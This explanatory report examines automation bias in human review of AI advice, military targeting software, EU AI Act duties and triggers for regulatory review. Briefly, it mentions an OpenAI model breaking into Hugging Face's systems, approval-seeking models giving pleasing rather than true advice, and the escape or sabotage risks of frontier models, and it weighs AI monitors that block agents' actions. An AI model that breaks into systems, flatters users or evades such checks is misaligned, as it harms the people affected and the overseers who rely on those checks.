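A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found that radiologists were much less accurate when given wrong suggestions than when given correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion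 was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers chose the error rate, so the study doesn't show how often a real product would mislead a radiologist.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs, some with advice from a simulated language model. The candidates were equally qualified men of different races, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates without AI advice or with neutral advice. When the model was racially biased, they picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026), a later study of bias in language models. An employer could still truthfully say that a person made each choice.

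Training may not stop doctors from relying too much on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which doctors who had taken a course on AI could choose to consult a chatbot's advice. Some received advice with planted errors. Bhargav Patel, who writes a medical newsletter, reports that the control group scored 84.9% and the doctors given flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The control group also had AI advice, but without errors, so the trial measures the effect of bad advice rather than of exposure to AI, which Patel blames. It doesn't show that doctors would do better with no AI advice.

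### Cadets and civilians

Future army officers seem to resist bad advice better than other people their age. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which could be wrong, and participants could change their answer.

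In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians in 9.0%. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the cadets may also have been more used to AI.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were accurate. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other. A false assurance about testing could therefore make even careful users more likely to accept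 mistakes.

Other studies have found weaker effects among experts doing familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In several of the nine, online workers were paid to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on realistic tasks. The mammogram study is an exception, but its simulated product may have misled the people reading the mammograms more often than a real one would.

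### Rejecting good advice

An assistant is also of little use if people ignore it when it is right. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high. The number of trials they analysed is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so they seem to have counted it as a rejection when people kept a correct answer because the AI agreed with it.

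Kahn and colleagues also cite a real case from 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference too small to show that the model helped. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reported a later trial in which doctors improved modestly when they used GPT-4. These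 models are old now, but the experiments show that a person with an assistant can do worse than the assistant alone.

People and AI systems do sometimes work well together. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on reading tissue samples, found that AI generally improved people's performance, although in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice from the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with the notes of those who did not. It found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, which suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot.

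So the word "assistant" can be accurate in one clinic and wrong in another that uses the same software. Review can also become less careful as models improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 good recommendations has less reason to examine the next one closely.

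### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known claim that human approval became a formality is about Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said that people often acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

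If both figures were right, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. Checking a target's sex would not have revealed that Lavender had wrongly marked a man as a militant.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said that its information systems were "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process" and that analysts had to examine each target independently. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack. The two accounts differ on both what Lavender was and how people used it.

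Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that analysts had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they say that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels commanders would accept. This would clear individual analysts of some of the blame, but it would also mean that commanders made an important decision before anyone looked at a particular target. If a commander lowers the score needed to count someone as a suspect, analysts receive more names and, unless the system is perfect, more mistakes. The software could still be a tool for analysts, as the army said.

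### The hearing on the pace of targeting

On 16 September 2026, members of Congress heard similar concerns about American targeting software. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists decision-support systems among the technologies changing how armed forces behave. It also mentions the loss of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions. According to Oliverio, critics at the hearing warned that AI targeting might move faster than people can authenticate it.

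The commission holds hearings on human rights but does not write legislation. Its five witnesses came from universities, policy institutes and campaign groups, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and none represented the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch says in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that it has documented Israel's use of automated military tools.

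Stanley (2026) had made the military's case to another committee, House Armed Services, in written testimony in May. Stanley said that AI can search large amounts of data faster than any analyst alone, and often more accurately, and thought the real breakthrough in Project Maven was to design the technology around how people make decisions under pressure. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in one Army unit using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000.

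That is a large saving, and analysts who no longer have to copy data between eight screens may have more time to think. But some of the 2,000 people might have noticed mistakes. If commanders use the time they save to attack more targets, reviewers may have no more time for each one than before.

David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told the news site Task & Purpose that the critical distinction was between AI that supports the process of attacking a target and AI that controls that process. The experiments suggest that an army can't tell which kind it has just by looking at who gives the final approval. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) makes the related criticism that current tests reveal little about how people treat a model's output under time pressure and in a military hierarchy.

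### What a reviewer needs

A person who approves a recommendation is making a decision only if they could realistically have reached a different one. That requires at least four things:

- **Time.** The reviewer needs long enough to examine the case, and a workload that allows it. *Stuck on Suggestions* did not find that time pressure made automation bias more frequent, but it had few cases of bias to compare and suggests that pressure may make the errors worse.
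- **Information.** The reviewer needs evidence besides the recommendation, such as the application itself or the original image. An explanation from the software is not enough. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, says that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.
- **Authority.** The reviewer must be able to reject the recommendation without asking permission or facing punishment for slowing things down. This is harder for a junior officer whose commander wants more targets.
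- **A record of overruling.** The organisation should record how often reviewers disagree with the software, and why. Without this, it can't tell whether they are doing anything.

In *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to guarantee the first two for anyone who approves a lethal attack. The California and Colorado rules on human reviewers also include authority and information.

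The effort of overruling a system also matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and were less likely to correct a mistake if doing so took extra work. If accepting the software's advice about an applicant takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation, the form encourages recruiters to agree. An employer that wanted independent judgement could ask for a short reason in both cases, or ask for the recruiter's opinion before showing the score.

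Reviewers who rarely overrule the software aren't necessarily careless. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and a reviewer rejects ten. If ten were wrong, the reviewer may have found them all, but if 50 were wrong, at least 40 got through. The organisation can check whether reviewers are missing mistakes by asking someone to assess a sample of cases without seeing the software's advice, or by planting some known mistakes. Airports use the second method when they insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to check that screeners notice them.

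### An assistant sold for everything

Even if reviewers are careful, people may use an assistant for work its maker did not intend. An office that bought a chatbot for writing emails can use it to rank job applicants without installing anything. The AI Act classes ranking applicants as a high-risk use, but not writing emails.

Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, high-risk uses of a broadly marketed system count as intended if the provider has not consistently excluded them. This applies particularly when the uses are feasible and the provider could reasonably have foreseen them.

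The Act normally distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition is outside that purpose. Under paragraph 12, however, a provider can be responsible for a foreseeable use it never ruled out, because that use can count as intended. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this as in effect a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and says it "may set a high bar". Many makers advertise their assistants for human resources, legal research and public administration, all of which overlap with the high-risk list.

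The usual restrictions in a usage policy might not be enough to exclude high-risk uses. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI's policy prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment "without human review". An employer could therefore rank applicants with ChatGPT if a recruiter checked the ranking. That use would still be high-risk, because human involvement does not change whether a use is on the high-risk list.

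### When the customer becomes the provider

Article 25(1) of the Act covers the opposite case, in which the provider ruled out a use and the customer went ahead anyway. A customer takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. It also takes on those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

Suppose a furniture shop with thirty employees uses a chatbot to rank applicants for a sales job. If the chatbot's maker advertises it for any office task and sets no consistent limits, the maker is already the provider of a high-risk system, and the shop has only the lighter duties of a deployer. If the maker excludes recruitment in all its documents, the shop may instead become the provider and take on the provider's duties for a model it did not train and cannot inspect.

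The applicants face the same software in both cases, but who has to check it depends on the maker's wording. When a customer becomes the provider, Article 25 normally requires the original maker to cooperate and supply the necessary information. The maker doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The shop could therefore take on a provider's duties without being entitled to that documentation.

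It is uncertain whether typing a request into a chatbot legally changes the system's purpose. DLA Piper thinks that whoever determines and directs a high-risk use bears the burden, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. A manager who pastes forty CVs into a chatbot may also not realise that the law is relevant. Asking the chatbot whether to use AI for hiring wouldn't help much either. *BiasLab* found that the models it tested uniformly gave answers in favour of it, and advises organisations not to rely on those answers.

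Makers of general-purpose systems had objected to this kind of responsibility before the Act became law. In a September 2022 paper for EU officials, which Time magazine later published, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Time reported that Google and Microsoft had also argued for placing the strictest duties on companies that deliberately apply AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build general-purpose systems.

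When a shop manager uses a chatbot to rank job applicants, the chatbot's maker doesn't know which job the shop is filling, who has applied or how much weight the manager gives to the ranking. The maker can't test for discrimination in a hiring process it has never seen, and if it had to treat every conceivable use as high-risk, it might withdraw useful features from everyone. But the shop can't retrain the model, and it would take far more work for 10,000 shops to test the same chatbot than for its maker to test it once. It would make sense for the maker to test how the model ranks applicants in general and for the employer to check how its staff use the results.

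Paragraph 12 may also encourage makers to write better exclusions without preventing the excluded uses. It doesn't require the software to refuse a prohibited request, so a maker could ban its use for recruitment in every document and still earn money from employers who ignored the ban.

### The case for AI that only answers

The strongest argument for keeping AI in an advisory role is about safety. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made it in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. The institute was working on how to give a very powerful AI goals that would make it safe. Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool.

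An agent and a "tool AI" both calculate which action would best achieve some goal. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool only shows the user the action, its likely results and some alternatives. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans a route better than a person can but doesn't drive the car. If an agent's goal is slightly wrong, it acts on the mistake, whereas a tool with the same flaw produces a bad plan that the user can reject.

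That protection works only if the user recognises a bad plan. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had the image in front of them and still often accepted the wrong rating. A plan from an AI much more capable than its user would be harder to check than a mammogram, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as checking gets harder. A tool can't act without someone's help, which is an advantage, but automation bias makes people more likely to give that help.

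Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied differently in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that people will prefer agents even if tools are safer. A system that waits for approval is slower and more expensive than one that acts without it, so companies that remove the wait will outcompete those that don't. Agents should also become more capable, because a system that can choose which data to look at and which experiments to run will learn more than one that passively receives information.

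### What people do with agents

Programmers' use of coding agents supports Branwen's prediction about users. Anthropic's Claude Code can write software, run commands and correct its own mistakes, and by default it asks permission before many of these actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

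These users were still paying attention. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This can be a sensible way to supervise, particularly in programming, where people can often undo a mistake. It would work poorly for an agent that sends rejection letters, because the applicant may have received the letter before anyone steps in.

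Having a user approve every step may not be much safer. Anthropic said in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, but someone who clicks "yes" that often may stop reading them. Anthropic responded by adding a mode in which another AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

The label "tool" can also stop being accurate when a model is used as an agent. The same language model that answers questions in a chat window can, with access to a terminal and a company's files, carry out the advice it would otherwise have given. An administrator can make that change in minutes. Annett and Giordano describe a similar range in military AI in *Losing the Loop*. When a system only analyses data and makes recommendations, the operator actively exercises judgement and other people can see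 who made the decision, but greater autonomy changes how people take part in decisions.

Karnofsky's warning about agents also looks stronger than it did in 2012. If the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems could only have written a plan for the attack, a person would have had to carry it out.

### An AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, has proposed a stricter kind of tool. His paper with colleagues, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would develop theories to explain the data. Another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities, so the system would express uncertainty when several theories fitted equally well. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop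 the idea.

Karnofsky's tool is safe mainly because it does not carry out its plans. Bengio also wants to avoid training the system to pursue goals or please people. A model that had learned to seek approval might give advice that people like instead of advice that is true, which could do harm even if the model were a chatbot that can't run commands.

Branwen's objection applies to the Scientist AI as well, since a system that only answers questions may lose customers to one that does the work. Bengio's proposal partly avoids this by using the Scientist AI to supervise agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, given the action and the situation, and block the action if

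P(harm | action, situation) > limit

People could then keep their agents, and the check would not depend on someone reading every request. Anthropic's automatic check works on a similar principle, but it uses a language model trained to be a helpful assistant, so it doesn't test whether a system without goals would be more reliable.

The limit would have to be very low for agents that work for a long time. If an agent takes 5,000 actions to complete a task, a limit of a one-in-a-thousand risk of harm per action could allow an average of up to five harmful actions per task. A limit of one in a million would keep the chance of any harm to at most 0.5%, but the supervisor would have to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, often in unfamiliar situations. It would also have to detect when actions that looked harmless separately were dangerous together.

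## What could trigger review instead of a label?

Lawmakers could require review when software influences a decision, when an outsider has classified it as risky, when its developer is very large, or when a specified event occurs after people start using it. All four triggers are already in use, though some only in other industries. Each would catch systems that escape review today, but each also has drawbacks.

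### Any help with a judgement

Canada's federal government uses a wider test of influence than Colorado or California now does. The Treasury Board Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in an administrative decision, meaning an official decision that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests.

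Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must comply with the directive if software gives an officer a score, a recommendation or just a summary of the client's file, even if the officer makes the final decision. The software doesn't have to be AI. The welfare office's hand-written program, which the EU's AI Act leaves out, would be covered if its rules replaced an official's judgement, but not if it only applied a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. Spam filters and programs that check whether a form is complete aren't covered either.

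Before using a covered system, the department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them, and the answers place the system at one of four levels. In the version of the directive that applied in April 2024, Level I systems needed no expert review, Levels II and III needed one outside expert, and Level IV needed two. A person had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and the Treasury Board had to approve a Level IV system.

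The Treasury Board Secretariat has applied the process to its own hiring. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations* describes a pilot that used software called Knockri to score recorded interviews for administrative and executive jobs. The Secretariat also published an algorithmic impact assessment. A New York employer could avoid an audit by giving such a score less weight than an interview, but in Canada the weight doesn't affect whether the directive applies.

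### Eighteen published assessments

The evidence on compliance is thin. In April 2024, CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported that Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University, had found 303 automated tools, 95% of them in federal agencies. The government's register held 18 impact assessments. A spokesperson said that the directive concerns only uses with a direct impact on individuals or businesses, and Redden's list did include software that looks for marine mammals in aerial photographs. An outsider can't calculate a rate of non-compliance from these figures without a list of the tools that should have had an assessment.

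The register of AI systems that the government published in November 2025 doesn't settle the question either. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed its 409 entries from 42 organisations and found that they present AI as "reliable tooling", with little about the discretion of the officials who use it. One entry describes software that highlights "essential details" for officers reviewing applications under the Temporary Foreign Worker Program. The software seems to help with an administrative decision, but a reader could easily take it for an office aid. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, suggested adding links to the impact assessments. Some of these are on the government's open data portal, where they are supposed to be.

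Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) produced nearly half of the published assessments, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. IRCC may use more of this software than other departments, or it may be more diligent about assessing it.

The best-known borderline case is IRCC's Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that gathers a visa applicant's details onto one screen and can flag keywords that officers have chosen. IRCC maintains in *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) that Chinook uses no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. The guide counts "presenting information from multiple sources to an officer" as assistance, which seems to cover Chinook. IRCC could reply that Chinook draws on a single database and only rearranges what the officer would read anyway. IRCC agreed to carry out an impact assessment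 after a parliamentary committee's recommendations, but its February 2024 briefing still gave autumn 2023 as the expected completion date.

The courts are unlikely to provide the missing review. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, explain that the Federal Court examines the officer's decision and reasons, so an applicant must link the tool to a specific error. In one case, the court overturned a refusal because the reasons, which were mostly boilerplate that seemed to come from Chinook, were illogical. But, as with targeting software, a small bias spread across thousands of cases would not be visible in any single file.

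The Canadian test also covers only the federal civil service. It doesn't apply to private employers, the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces. The government exempts national security systems but encourages departments to comply where they can. The US House bill on targeting software would apply a similar test of influence to the Pentagon.

### Letting someone else choose the category

A Canadian department still fills in its own questionnaire, but medical-device regulators decide, or at least check, which category a product belongs in.

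In the United States, the FDA divides devices into three classes by risk. A new type of device starts in Class III, the strictest, even if its maker considers it harmless. The maker can then ask the FDA to put it in a lower class. One example is IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor having to interpret the image. In 2018, after examining a study of 900 patients, the FDA put IDx-DR in Class II and set conditions that later products of the same type must also meet.

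This works because the product stays in the strict category by default if the maker says nothing. Under the AI Act's filter, a provider puts its own product in the light category and waits to see whether anyone objects. A similar rule for AI could treat every system on the high-risk list as high-risk until an authority or an independent assessor confirmed the exemption. The authority could start with the EU's register of exempted systems.

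European device law is weaker on this point. The manufacturer proposes a product's class and a private "notified body" checks it before sale, except for most products in Class I, the lowest class, which manufacturers classify themselves. A company that wrongly chose Class I might never be checked by a notified body. The EU has reduced the problem by putting most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a higher class. For AI, it would make sense to start by checking companies that claim the lightest category, since those that accept the strict one have little reason to misstate their classification.

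Outside classification is slow and expensive. The FDA charges more than $150,000 to consider a request like the one for IDx-DR, though small businesses pay a quarter of that. In 2023 the EU gave many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to meet its new rules, partly because the notified bodies could not review them in time. Notified bodies also have a conflict of interest, because they are paid by the companies they check. The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed that private bodies oversee AI developers, which could create the same conflict, though *Liability for Misuse of Models* notes that the government would license these bodies and review the licences periodically.

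An independent assessor also depends on what the maker discloses. If a company describes a ranking program as a filing system and supplies only the filing screens, the assessor may confirm the wrong category. The assessor needs access to the working product and, ideally, to a customer who uses it.

### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the companies that build the most powerful AI, instead of particular models or uses. Its sample law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a rule to cover five to ten American firms if lawmakers set the threshold high enough.

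They compare AI developers to banks. A drug stays much the same after it is made, so a regulator can approve it product by product. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its internal processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. A frontier laboratory has the same problem. It could lose a valuable algorithm to a spy, hire a saboteur, or run hundreds of small models together that are dangerous only as a group. Reviewing one model at a time would miss all of these.

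The proposal also makes it unnecessary to decide what counts as a new model. OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model", and its duties depended on that label. Under a developer-based law, OpenAI might instead have to report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or deploying, including unreleased models, and report major decisions between those reports. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would give laboratories a reason not to look for them, while a spending trigger applies regardless of test results.

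They confidently answer the objection that a company might split its research among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and with so few firms involved, the trick would be obvious. Their sample definition may be easier to dispute than they suggest. It covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a company could argue about a project's aim much as a provider argues about intended purpose.

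They take a second objection more seriously. If dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, a company far below the threshold could build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for such firms, and the falling cost of training makes this problem more pressing than it was in 2025. They also exclude narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims. This would probably exclude Evo 2, the model that writes genetic sequences, as well.

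Critics of similar schemes worry more about who supervises developers than about which developers are covered. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer, and opponents fear that the industry would capture it or that it would stifle development. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate frontier risks, and points to the industry-run body that regulates American stockbrokers as one model. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no current law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. A spending trigger alone wouldn't create that requirement.

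### Waiting to see what happens

Regulators can also start a review once a product is in use. In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles were present. The Level 2 classification exempted Tesla from needing a permit in California, but not from a federal defect investigation. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add controls meant to keep drivers attentive.

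The number of users can be a trigger too. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, puts extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including a yearly risk assessment and an independent audit. A small platform can become subject to these duties by gaining users, without changing its product. A similar rule for AI could require a review when a certain number of employers used an assistant, or when targeting software proposed more than a certain number of targets a day.

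Canada also has a rule for changes of function, which requires its departments to update an impact assessment when they significantly modify a system. The Government of Canada gives examples such as improving the system's analytical abilities, using it on a different group of people, or lending it to another department for another service. Security patches, routine maintenance, moving the software to another server, and retraining that leaves its abilities largely unchanged don't count. Under this rule, an office that bought a chatbot for emails and then used it to rank applicants would need a new review.

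These triggers rely on evidence from use instead of predictions, and they spare the many products that never cause trouble. But unless the trigger is scale or a change of function, review starts only after somebody has been harmed and somebody has noticed. Harm is harder to notice when a job applicant is rejected, usually with a short email, than when a car crash leaves wreckage and a police report. New York's two complaints in two years suggest that rejected applicants rarely complain. Requiring companies to report incidents also gives them a reason not to look for any.

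### Three cases

The table applies the four triggers to a program that filters job applicants, software that ranks military targets for an officer, and a frontier model that a laboratory uses only internally. It assumes that lawmakers apply each trigger to the system's sector. Canada, for example, has not done so for its armed forces.

| Trigger | Hiring filter | Military target-ranking tool | Unreleased frontier model |
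|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the outcome | Reached, even if a recruiter decides | Reached, even if an officer selects every target | Mostly missed, because it may influence no decision about a particular person |
| Classification by an outsider | Reached, if exempt products also need confirmation | Reached, if the assessor has security clearance and is independent of the buyer | Reached only if the laboratory must submit models before internal use |
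| Size of the developer | Missed, unless a very large AI developer makes it | Partly reached: the maker of the underlying model may be covered, but not the military's use of it | Reached |
| Events after deployment | Reached late, and only if someone detects a pattern or the use grows or changes | Reached after a wrong strike, a jump in use or a change of function | Reached after an internal incident, if the rule covers internal use |

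A test of influence suits the hiring filter and the targeting tool because each process ends in a decision about a person or a target. It does little about the unreleased model, whose main dangers are theft, sabotage and escape. The developer trigger suits that model best, but it is almost useless for hiring, where a ten-person firm can sell a biased filter to a thousand employers. Classification by outsiders could cover all three, but only if someone is required to hand over the system. Review after an incident can only supplement earlier testing of the targeting tool, because people would have to die before the review began.

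### What wider triggers would cost

A broader trigger subjects more harmless software to review. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It required impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a "material impact" on access to jobs and services. It defined "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Faced with that much paperwork, some companies would not use AI at all, and others would let only senior managers decide where to use it.

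Reviewing more systems can also make each review worse. Suppose a government has 2,000 working days a year for review. If a narrow trigger selects 40 systems, each gets 50 days. If a wider one selects 500, each gets four, which may be enough to read the documents but not to test the software. The wider trigger selects more of the dangerous systems, but it could easily do more harm than good unless the budget grows too.

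Canada varies the depth of review, from almost nothing at Level I to Treasury Board approval at Level IV. This saves a great deal of work, but the level depends on the department's own answers to a questionnaire, so people would argue about those answers instead of the label. The cost would still be hardest on small firms, since a €400,000 review is a minor expense for Microsoft but could put a company with thirty employees out of business. Exempting small firms would spare them that cost, but it would leave the people their software rejects without the protection of a review.

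Each of these triggers also has a boundary that people can dispute or work around. Officials can argue about whether a rule leaves room for judgement, a laboratory about which salaries count as AI research, and a supplier about whether an update was maintenance. Nvidia designed a chip to fall just below an export threshold, and a company could keep its spending or user numbers just below a threshold too. Some disputes are easier to settle than others. An auditor can check research spending against the accounts, but deciding whether a system "assists judgement" may require watching an officer at work.

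A government could avoid arguments about which models need review by not disclosing its criteria. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". A laboratory that doesn't know the criteria can't relabel a model to escape them, but it also can't prepare for the review, and nobody outside the government can tell whether officials treat similar models alike.
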